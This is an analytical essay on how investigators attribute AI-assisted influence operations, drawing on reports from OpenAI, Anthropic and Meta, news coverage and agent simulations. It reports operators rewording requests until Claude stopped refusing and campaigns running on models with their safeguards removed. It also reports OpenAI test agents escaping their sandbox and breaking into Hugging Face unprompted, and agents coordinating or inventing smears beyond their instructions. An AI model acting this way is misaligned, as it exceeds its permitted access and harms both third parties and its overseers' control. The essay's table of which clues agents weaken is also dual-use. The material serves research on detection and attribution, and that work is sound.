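The users' other work makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. One of them wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, including one called "American Observer", and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. The summaries may have been for a supervisor, or the user may have found Russian easier to read.

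OpenAI's models hadn't generated the articles on the institute's website, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and looked for traces of translation instead. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the former government of socialists, liberals and greens. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colors. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use the word. This suggests that the article was machine-translated from a Slavic language, though not necessarily Russian.

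OpenAI's investigators also checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited Yunas Samad's Cambridge University Press article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at another university. It attributed a Migration Policy Institute paper to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the paper's real authors is Kate Hooper, so somebody may have searched for the wrong name and copied Howell's photo.

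Journalists and the supposed experts could check this part without OpenAI's help. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and noticed that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three of its current and former experts were also listed and that none of them had heard of the institute. All of this is strong evidence that the site deceived its readers, but not of where the people running it were.

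There were also people in Israel. OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real individuals there had represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. It says it can't determine how they were connected to the institute or to the operators in Russia. Russians may have built the institute and recruited Israelis who believed in it. Or people in Israel may have set it up and hired promoters who happened to be in Russia. The ChatGPT logs fit both accounts, because they record the promotion of the site and not its construction. (The sovereignty index on the site, which favored Russia, makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.)

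OpenAI therefore named a country, but not an organization or government. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the institute as apparently at the center of "a Russian influence operation". That is a fair summary, but a reader could easily take "Russian" to mean the Russian government. Fortune reports that the institute rejected the suggestion that it wasn't a legitimate think tank.

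### Operators who write reports for their bosses

An investigator can learn more from status reports than from posts, because the reports describe the organization behind the posts. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, later Japan's first female prime minister, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help and broadly followed the plan.

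The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for this odd phrase and found a few uses on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes on the report's themes. The user had asked for the plan before the hashtag started to spread, which matters because anyone could have described the campaign after seeing it online.

The user's reports also described many older operations, which the user called "cyber special operations". One was a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall", with personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI recognized the name from the logo of a site that it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

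OpenAI linked the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". It also said the evidence suggests that Chinese law enforcement is carrying out this strategy with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It named a part of the Chinese state, but not a particular bureau or the official who approved the work. The hashtag and website matches are good evidence of a link to known operations. The evidence for the staffing figures is weaker because it comes from one user's reports, including a claim of 300 operators in the user's province. OpenAI says it can't prove or disprove everything the user wrote.

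Reports that people write for their superiors can mislead because the writers want to look successful, as a case from October 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to report on their work to unspecified superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish news report about it drew a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do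 with.

The operation's front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research and did not know they worked for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators seem to have controlled the center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". An investigator who interviewed the employees might have traced the operation only to her, but OpenAI could see that the users behind her wrote in Russian and appeared to be in Russia.

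OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to a specific actor. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the evidence suggested connections to Politology, an organization also known as La Compania and reportedly a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. OpenAI was therefore fairly clear about the country, named a possible organization, and did not hold the Russian state responsible.

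OpenAI was less able to attribute an Iranian operation it named Bogus Bylines, which invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. NBC News counted at least 21 articles in one of them, Middle East Monitor, according to NPR. The users mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Persian, and they too had it draft internal reports. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm. It named Iran as the place of origin but didn't attribute the operation to any organization or state. If the operator was a firm, the client is also unknown and may not be Iranian.

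### How far up the chain Anthropic got

The four Anthropic cases below differ greatly in size, but the largest networks are not the ones that Anthropic traced furthest.

| Case | Size | Whom Anthropic named | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | One Claude account supplying daily content for a radio station, Telegram channels and local outlets | Politology, and through it the Russian state | Who gave the user orders |
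| LKM Company, France | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts and at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | The company | Its customers |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, with plans for all 222 Malaysian constituencies | The company | Whether anyone in Malaysia was paying |
| Russian state media | Four Claude accounts | Several state outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | How much of the outlets' output came from Claude |

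A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to run much of the work of Radio Lengo Songo. The user had Claude write scripts and employment contracts, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to fire. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". This is good evidence that the user managed the operation, since a freelance writer wouldn't draw up employment contracts. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, had already reported that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

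Anthropic linked the user to Politology and called the operation state-directed. The attribution to the state depends on an outside assessment, cited by Anthropic, that Politology came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in late 2023. Anthropic doesn't describe any messages from the SVR in the user's account or explain how it linked the user to Politology. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the original tip and also confirmed the identities of the people involved, so its confirmation isn't independent.

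Anthropic traced the French network mainly through its websites. Somebody had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. All the sites ran through a single deployment on a hosting service, which tied them to one account. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic attributed the network to LKM Company, an advertising agency. The shared deployment strongly suggests that the sites had one operator, but Anthropic says less about what connects that operator to the agency.

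Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were. The articles took different political sides in different countries, which fits a business that serves whoever pays. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the Congolese conflict, because the network published 318 articles on Congo, typically supporting its government's position. But those were less than 4% of all the articles. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo, which is a better clue. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work, and the available clues wouldn't justify naming one.

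The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim sold its election manipulation platform as a service. Anthropic had the company's marketing language and could watch the user build the tools with Claude, including dashboards to control the fake accounts and "warm-up" routines that made new accounts look real before they were used. One request was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. This doesn't establish that the prime minister or his staff had asked for them. The company might have been preparing a demonstration for a prospective customer. It was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got the contract.

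In the Russian state-media cases, Anthropic could largely tell who was responsible from where the text was published. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, and another worked for a state-owned outlet. A post by Sputnik Africa on X matched Claude's text exactly, and at least one piece Claude wrote was broadcast on Russian television or radio. Anthropic has high confidence that the users passed their output to state media. The publishers' ownership was already public, so Anthropic didn't have to look for a hidden client. But a state outlet publishing a false story about Moldova's president is not evidence that an official ordered that story.

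Anthropic could name the operator in all four cases, at least as a company or institution. It could name a state sponsor only when the operator already belonged to a known state institution or to an organization that others had connected to one. With the two commercial firms, Anthropic faced an obstacle that platforms often face too, because a firm's customers can commission the work without opening an account with Anthropic.

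### Combining the two kinds of evidence

An AI provider and a social media platform can each see evidence that the other cannot. OpenAI began investigating an operation it named No Bell after a lead from Meta. The operation's Facebook pages posed as African news outlets, and some had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI found a ChatGPT user who mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions attributed to a manager. The instructions included detailed feedback on articles. African news sites published some of these articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no record of him there, and his photo matched that of a law student in St. Petersburg.

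OpenAI looked for the operation because of Meta's pages, and the prompts showed that a user had a boss. But the boss's name and employer remained unknown, and OpenAI said only that the account likely originated in Russia. Combining evidence from two companies may make an attribution more reliable without identifying the responsible actor more precisely.

Providers also warn each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier removal. Anthropic then found a Claude account that produced political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. The same template was also used to advertise Kenyan shops. Anthropic believes the campaign was local and plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but doesn't know who ran it.

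Anthropic has published the French network's deployment identifier so that other companies can search for it. The identifier is more useful to them than a description of the articles, because a model can keep rewording the articles. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also gave information about both October operations to the relevant authorities.

### What providers miss, and what they leave out

Account data is less useful when users hide their location. Both companies refuse customers from certain countries, so anyone who uses their services from those countries has to hide their location, including people who just want help with homework. An operator can also spread the work over many accounts. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29, and Anthropic had to recognize the repeated pattern of batches to see that they were all part of one operation.

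The account holder may not be the operator. Anthropic found criminals running fake resale services that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the Anthropic logins of anyone who signed up. In another case, a French-speaking hacker used stolen access keys and mixed his or her traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. Neither was an influence operation, but an influence operator could use the same methods. An investigator who relied on the account's registration details would then blame the victim of the theft.

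Published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but outsiders don't know how many others it missed or decided not to publish. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against concluding too much from a single OpenAI report.

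Published reports probably overrepresent careless operators, including the users in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed their own operational security. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places many requests in a "gray zone", because translating a text, modifying code or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An operator who asks only for translations and never mentions a boss or a campaign gives a provider little to notice. The published cases may therefore make attribution look easier than it usually is.

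Providers are also judging the misuse of products they sell. A company looks good if its model refused a request or if the company stopped an operation early, and outsiders can't read the logs to see what else happened. Anthropic still publishes some unflattering details. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the staff scores at the Central African radio station, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and carried on. The Turkish company's staff also met refusals, and negotiated milder wording until they could continue.

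OpenAI had a more direct interest in a campaign it called "Tech and Tariffs", in which Chinese operators falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put the campaign in Category One, the lowest of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads, but wrote that it "should raise concerns" because it targeted a private company in a strategically important industry. The operators also criticized AI infrastructure, which OpenAI described as a foundation of American technological leadership. The attribution may well be right, but OpenAI was the campaign's target, held the evidence, and judged how much the campaign mattered.

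AI providers can't see how people use open-weight models that are run privately. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The anti-Takaichi posts that OpenAI found didn't appear to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the plan and the paperwork. If the user had used a local model for both, OpenAI would have had no record of either.

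## What automation removes from the evidence and what it leaves

An operator who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no prompts for a provider to read. Several influence campaigns apparently worked this way in 2026, according to the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). Operators in Iran, China and Israel used Chinese open-weight models to build hundreds of AI agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics and coordinated their messages, with very little human involvement. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

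US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts still concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed, and traced two others to private Israeli companies. Outsiders can check little of this, because the Times relied on security researchers and on US officials who weren't authorized to speak publicly. Those officials are the source for the claim that agents handled every stage, and for much of the case for state backing. They said less about the Chinese campaign than about the Iranian one, only that it experimented with the same basic approach, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times story.

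### The Iranian network, as officials and Meta describe it

Meta seems to have described the same Iranian campaign a month before the Times did. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, describes accounts that posed as everyday Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views. They had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts from Iran whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, posted anti-Republican content and tagged journalists and politicians to propose working together. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers.

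The Times mentions Meta's report without saying that the two networks are the same, so the match is an inference. It is fairly safe, because two separate Iranian networks with the same disguise, politics and months of activity would be unlikely to have almost the same number of followers as well.

If it is one network, the two descriptions differ on who was behind it and how AI was used. Meta found "links to actors in Iran" and did not mention the Iranian government. It said that AI had generated some of the content, but not that agents ran the accounts. Elsewhere in the same report, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale.

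Both descriptions could still be accurate. Intelligence agencies may have intercepts showing who ordered the campaign and what software it used, whereas Meta can't see a model running on a computer in Iran. Meta may also have known more than it published. But the officials may have overstated how much the agents did alone. Thirty-five accounts are not many for a campaign run by agents, although the network may have had others on X and TikTok. And if the Times' follower count came from Meta, directly or through officials, the close match between the figures is evidence only that both were describing the same accounts.

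The attribution with the best public support is to IntelEye, because the company admits running the agents. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts about Israel's approaching election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Sellek called this defensive research.

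A US security official gave the Times a different version, in which the agents created thousands of accounts themselves. The difference matters to an investigator because, if Sellek is correct, someone sold IntelEye its accounts and may have a record of the buyer. There would be no seller to trace if the agents created the accounts.

### What agents change, clue by clue

In the port case, the marketing firm's 300 accounts stopped posting on another country's public holidays and logged in from the same few devices. AI agents wouldn't stop for the holidays, but they would still have to log in from somewhere. Most of the clues investigators use depend either on people, like the holiday breaks, or on equipment and money, like the shared devices.

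| Clue | What it may reveal when people do the work | Effect of using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | The operator's time zone and holidays | Weaker |
| Language errors | The writer's first language | Weaker |
| Writing style | One writer behind several accounts | Weaker for identifying a writer, still useful for linking accounts |
| Skill level | The operator's training and resources | Weaker |
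| Staff overlap | Somebody known from an earlier operation | Weaker, because fewer people take part |
| Account purchase | The seller, and perhaps the buyer | Unchanged, unless agents open the accounts |
| Hosting | Who rents the servers | Unchanged |
| Payments | Who funds the work | Unchanged in kind, but there may be fewer of them |
| Devices | One operator behind many accounts | Unchanged, with possible new traces of automated browsing |
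| Timing | Coordination, or advance knowledge of an event | Still useful for coordination, weaker for advance knowledge |
| Reused instruction files | Little, if managers give instructions aloud | New trace |
| Strategic aim | Who might benefit | As weak as before |

Language errors were becoming less useful as evidence before agents arrived. In 2024 OpenAI named a Russian network Bad Grammar for its "repeated posting of ungrammatical English", according to Atlas News' *Threat Intelligence Report Shows ChatGPT Use in Influence Operations* (2024). The network was using OpenAI's models, so access to AI didn't guarantee good English. AI has since narrowed the gaps in language and cultural knowledge that used to expose Iranian campaigns, according to an article in The Jerusalem Post.

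Operators' daily routines are also getting harder to infer from their accounts. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American company Two Six Technologies, compared pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that both groups now post more slowly. More of the pro-Russia accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. If that quiet period is programmed, it fits the invented person's time zone and reveals nothing about the operator's. The pro-Russia accounts also use a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. Better translation hides the writer's first language, but few real people post in six languages, so using that many may draw attention to the account.

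Skill is a poor guide to who is responsible. Writing about hacking in September 2026, Anthropic said that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". An activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. Anthropic didn't make the same claim about influence operations, where skill was probably never a good clue. The Times' sources called the agent-run campaigns crude, including the two they attributed to states.

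The size of an operation used to be somewhat more informative, because thousands of accounts that posted often implied a large staff and somebody who could pay it. *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025), a study at King's College London, undermines this inference. Olejnik tested four small models on a powerful laptop, having each write in the voice of an assigned persona, such as a nationalist or a sarcastic teenager. Another model scored the drafts for qualities such as relevance and tone. In his design for a fully automatic system, a controller approves drafts, a scheduler posts them, a memory keeps the persona from repeating itself, and an optimizer measures what works. A person only has to set the goals and rules at the start.

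Olejnik found that the personas stayed consistent whichever model wrote the text, and that they argued their positions more strongly in back-and-forth exchanges than in single replies. This shows that one person can produce the text for many convincing characters, but not that the accounts would survive on a platform or persuade anybody. The scores may also be too high, since Qwen3 both wrote some of the text and did the scoring.

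If the persona matters more than the model, writing style will tell an investigator more about the instructions than about the person who wrote them. A distinctive phrase that recurs weeks apart may link two accounts to the same system, but it won't reveal where the operator grew up. Knowing that a machine wrote the text helps even less. Every network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, so finding AI text eliminates almost no suspects. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review, cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism more than half the time. Such mistakes are a problem for anyone trying to filter out AI text, but they hardly matter for attribution.

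### Machines, money and timing

Olejnik advises investigators to trace the infrastructure. He argues that an operator can replace a model in an afternoon but takes longer to replace the servers, the proxies and the software that directs the agents. The Iranian network aimed at Americans gives his argument some support. Its operators used only US and Canadian network addresses, and Meta still connected them to Iran, although it didn't publish the evidence for that connection.

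Agents also need accounts, which have a large market. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to age them for later use. It reported them as a fraud problem, but influence operators buy accounts too. Some profiles in the network that Meta labeled as originating in France and Spain appeared to come from account farms. Two Six Technologies found Russian and Chinese operators reusing old accounts for new campaigns. One account that shared a smear of Armenia's prime minister dated from 2024 and had a profile that identified it with the United States.

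An account seller is a useful witness if somebody can compel them to talk. But two operations that bought from the same seller may have nothing else in common. An old account can also mislead an investigator, because its early posts may come from a previous owner.

Money will remain good evidence, though an automated operation may spend less where a platform can see it. Meta describes an Israeli influence-for-hire operation whose operators called their method "Mother-Child". Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the posts of a few main accounts, so that more people would see those posts. The operation had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and 4 pages, and about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram. It spent around $100 on ads, while a Russian network in the same report, with 16 Facebook accounts and 24 pages, spent about $27,600. The automated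 comments may have partly replaced ads, and they left no payment record with Meta.

Timing can link accounts to one another. Olejnik points to bursts of almost simultaneous replies and an unusually regular pace. These are signs that the accounts share a system, but they don't identify who owns it.

Timing can also suggest a sponsor, if posts line up with events that only some people knew were coming. Citizen Lab exposed PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. According to its findings, as relayed in Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025), the network dates from 2023 but did almost nothing until January 2025, and at least some of its activity seemed synchronized with Israel's military campaign against Iran that June. The post concludes that Israel was probably responsible.

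Agents make a quick response alone much weaker evidence of advance knowledge. When people post within minutes of an air strike, an investigator may reasonably suspect that somebody warned them, but software that watches the news could respond just as quickly without any warning. Material that somebody must have prepared before the strike would still be good evidence of advance knowledge, and so would a post that appeared before any public report.

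### Instructions as evidence

A manager can instruct a team of people orally, but an agent needs its goal in a form that software can read. The agent may also keep a log of what it has done, so that it doesn't repeat itself. In the port case, the firm's instruction file might mention the lease and the date of the vote, and possibly the client. Anyone who seized the server could read the file. If the same unusual file turned up on a second server, it would connect two campaigns even if they had no accounts or topics in common.

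Anthropic observed a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets in which AI agents registered domains, sent phishing emails and rebuilt any malware that security software had detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the reusable instruction files, called skills, that guided the agents. Those edits may be the best remaining evidence of the operator's working hours, since they happen when a person is at the keyboard.

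Anthropic could observe this only because the operator was using Claude. Even when investigators obtain such files, other operators may have the same ones. Anthropic mentions public frameworks for automated hacking, such as PentAGI, that anyone can download, so finding the same one in two operations is weak evidence that the same actor ran both.

The instructions could also settle a campaign's purpose, which outsiders often have to guess from the posts. The Mother-Child operation published partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran anti-Muslim campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. It also used a few automated accounts in New York City's mayoral race. A single sponsor is unlikely to have wanted all of that. The mixture fits Meta's judgment that the operation probably worked for several clients, but it doesn't identify any of them.

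### Whether platforms can still find the accounts

Meta says that agents and better AI text have not defeated its methods. It says it found the networks in its August report through behavior, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". It also thinks that human, technical and organizational bottlenecks still keep operators from automating everything, as they do in ordinary companies. It describes the defenders' advantage as real but "likely not indefinite", and expects the next phase to depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on content quality.

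Most of Meta's evidence comes from operations that were less autonomous than the ones in the Times. The Mother-Child operators connected an AI company's service to their fake accounts to produce comments automatically. As Meta describes it, this setup is closer to the fixed pipeline in the port case than to agents that plan a campaign. Because the operators used the AI company's service, the company could also have logged what they did.

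Finding accounts is also easier than finding out who is responsible for them. Meta removed more than 1,250 Mother-Child accounts and concluded that individuals in Israel were running an influence business, but it did not publicly name the business or its clients. Behavioral detection, as Meta uses the term, can keep working even if attribution goes no further than this.

Data from Two Six Technologies also show no surge in accounts or posts, which one might expect if Russian and Chinese operators were widely using agents to produce them. The accounts that the company tracks cut their posting in half between 2024 and 2026, and their number fluctuated between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Two Six concludes that the operators aren't widely using agents to create accounts, either because they lack the skill or because X is good enough at blocking them. The operators do seem to use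 AI for pictures and translation. By 2026, pro-Russia accounts were putting images in their original posts more than four times as often as in 2024, and pro-China accounts about twice as often.

This doesn't contradict the Times. Two Six studied only X and didn't study Iran. It looked for accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Russia, pro-China or anti-Ukraine content, and it excluded deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics. It would therefore have excluded a Russian-run account that behaved like the fake Americans in the Iranian network. The study would also have recorded a fall in posting if some operators had moved to accounts it can't recognize, though nothing in the data shows that they did.

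Two Six reports that its models had an average precision of 86%, meaning that about 14 in every 100 accounts they flagged were mistakes. It also reports an average recall of 83%, which is the share of inauthentic accounts the models caught. Recall can only be measured on accounts that somebody has already labeled, so the figure doesn't cover operations that nobody has discovered.

Every study of real operations is limited to some degree to the operations that investigators detected. Meta can say that behavioral signals exposed all the networks it found, but it found them by looking for such signals. The networks it missed would show where the method fails. The campaigns the Times described may have looked crude because agents do crude work, or because investigators had noticed only the crude ones. Olejnik warned in 2025 that serious operators would avoid models run by companies and would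 therefore rarely appear in those companies' threat reports. He also expected broader use of automated systems as early as 2026, which fits what the Times later reported.

Platforms could measure how many fake accounts they miss if somebody they trusted ran some on purpose and counted how many remained active. IntelEye says it was doing defensive research of roughly this kind, and Meta says it detected and removed most of the accounts. But Sellek acknowledged that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the test. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the episode without knowing why 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts never worked, since some may already have been unusable when IntelEye bought them.

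### Coordination without a coordinator

Simulations avoid the problem of undetected cases because the researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built an artificial social network of 50 agents at the University of Southern California. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. The researchers ran each version of the simulation three times, for 50 rounds each time.

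The versions differed in what the ten campaigners knew. In the simplest, each knew the goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organized, they met privately every five rounds to review their results, and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into a ranked list of five. No person chose the campaigners' actions or gave them rules for coordinating in any version.

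The researchers compared the posts that each pair of campaigners had re-shared and scored the overlap from 0 (no posts in common) to 1 (a complete match). They gave more weight to posts that few agents had shared, for the same reason that a rare analytics tag is better evidence than a free security certificate. They also measured how similar the campaigners' own posts were and how densely the campaigners followed and replied to one another.

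Coordination rose on all these measures as the agents knew more. The campaigners formed tighter clusters, wrote more alike and re-shared the same posts more often, and their hashtag spread sooner. Telling the agents only who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as having them meet and vote.

Platforms look for tight clusters and synchronized sharing, so agents that behaved this way would make it easier for investigators to link their accounts. But the same pattern would reveal less about how people had organized the campaign. Meta inferred from the African freelancers' matching ads that one source was probably assigning their tasks. Agents could behave similarly even if nobody had assigned them any tasks since the first instruction.

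Ten campaigners on an artificial network are weak evidence for predictions about real campaigns. The ordinary users were also language models, which may be easier or harder to influence than people. The campaigners had no reason to hide, because no investigators were trying to catch them.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, are more worried about campaigns in which coordination is hard to see. They use the term "AI swarms" for persistent groups of agents that keep stable identities, adapt to feedback from the platform and pass as ordinary users. Each account can have its own voice and join a conversation at a different time while the group pushes one story. A single account or post would then reveal very little, and an investigator would need data on how the whole group behaved over time and often across platforms, which few outsiders have. Real people can make the evidence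 more confusing by posting centrally written AI content from their own accounts, which the researchers call cyborg propaganda.

Olejnik and colleagues responded with a simulator that records every step. They ran it with up to 100,000 agents, most of them playing civilians. Others play operators with public accounts, and a manager sends the operators private guidance but never posts. They measure a campaign's effect by running the same population with and without the operators. If support for a policy rose by 5 points with the operators and by 2 points without them, the campaign's effect would be 3 points. They stress that such figures describe the simulated civilians and don't estimate how much real people would change their views.

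The manager is the part of the design that matters most for attribution, because its guidance reaches the public only through what the operators post. A researcher using the simulator can trace a change in opinion back to the post that caused it and see what the manager was doing at the time. A platform investigating a real campaign of this kind would have the posts and the login records, but the manager might run on a computer that never connects to the platform.

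### When nobody ordered the harm

In the campaigns that the Times reported, people wanted to influence politics and used agents to do the work. An agent can also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Suppose the port firm tells its agents to raise support for the lease, and one of them invents and posts a story that the leader of the dockworkers' union takes bribes. Even if nobody at the firm approved the story, the platform would see the same post and the same logins as if the firm's director had dictated it.

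The firm is still the operator, since it started the agents, gave them their goal and profited from the result. But it matters whether the firm ordered the smear, saw it and left it up, or never knew about it. The posts alone can't show which happened. The instruction file and the logs might, especially if an earlier run had produced a similar lie and the firm had changed nothing.

The simulation at the University of Southern California is a milder example of the same gap. The researchers asked the agents to make a hashtag popular, and the agents began amplifying each other without being told to. Someone who asks only for a result still causes what follows, but may not know how it came about.

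In a cybersecurity case that Meta disclosed, nobody wanted the result. An outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and during testing an unreleased version of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 interacted with a real website. Meta mentions the incident separately from its cases of deliberate misuse. It wasn't an influence operation, but it shows how an investigator might correctly trace traffic to a test and then wrongly infer that Meta had a reason to interfere with the website. Who benefits from an act is weak evidence of who is responsible in any case, and it becomes misleading when nobody intended the act, because an investigator can nearly always find someone who benefits.

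IntelEye is harder to classify. Its staff deliberately gave agents control of accounts on real platforms before a real election, so the comments weren't accidental. Sellek says the purpose was to learn how people could misuse poorly protected models. The agents commented both for and against Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test because a test doesn't need to favor a candidate. It is also consistent with a company preparing a demonstration for customers or trying to inflame both sides. A test plan written before IntelEye bought the accounts would be better evidence of its purpose than anything the agents posted.

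## Tracing an agent to an account or a model

When OpenAI finds a suspicious customer, it can search the internet for text that the customer generated. Tracing a post or an attack back to the customer behind it is much harder. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a split in the evidence. Victims can see what an agent did and which accounts and network addresses it used. The company that runs the model can see which customer's account the requests came from, but not what the agent did with the answers, so neither can link the agent's actions to the customer on its own.

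Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can still solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal orders. But they are concerned about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organizations, and agents may cause incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used the log to reconstruct a timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether that model ran on a commercial provider's servers or the attacker's own computers.

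The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to have no open internet access. Agents in the test broke out and searched for material that would help them solve the test problems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that its monitoring tool had caught agents scanning its internal network on June 27, and that staff traced the activity to the hacking test but decided not to stop it. On July 17, before it knew its own agents were involved, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

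OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the break-in at Hugging Face to the agents on July 20. After a security alert the day before, OpenAI's staff had found that the agents were storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, these matches were much stronger evidence than the credentials alone, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where anyone could have picked them up.

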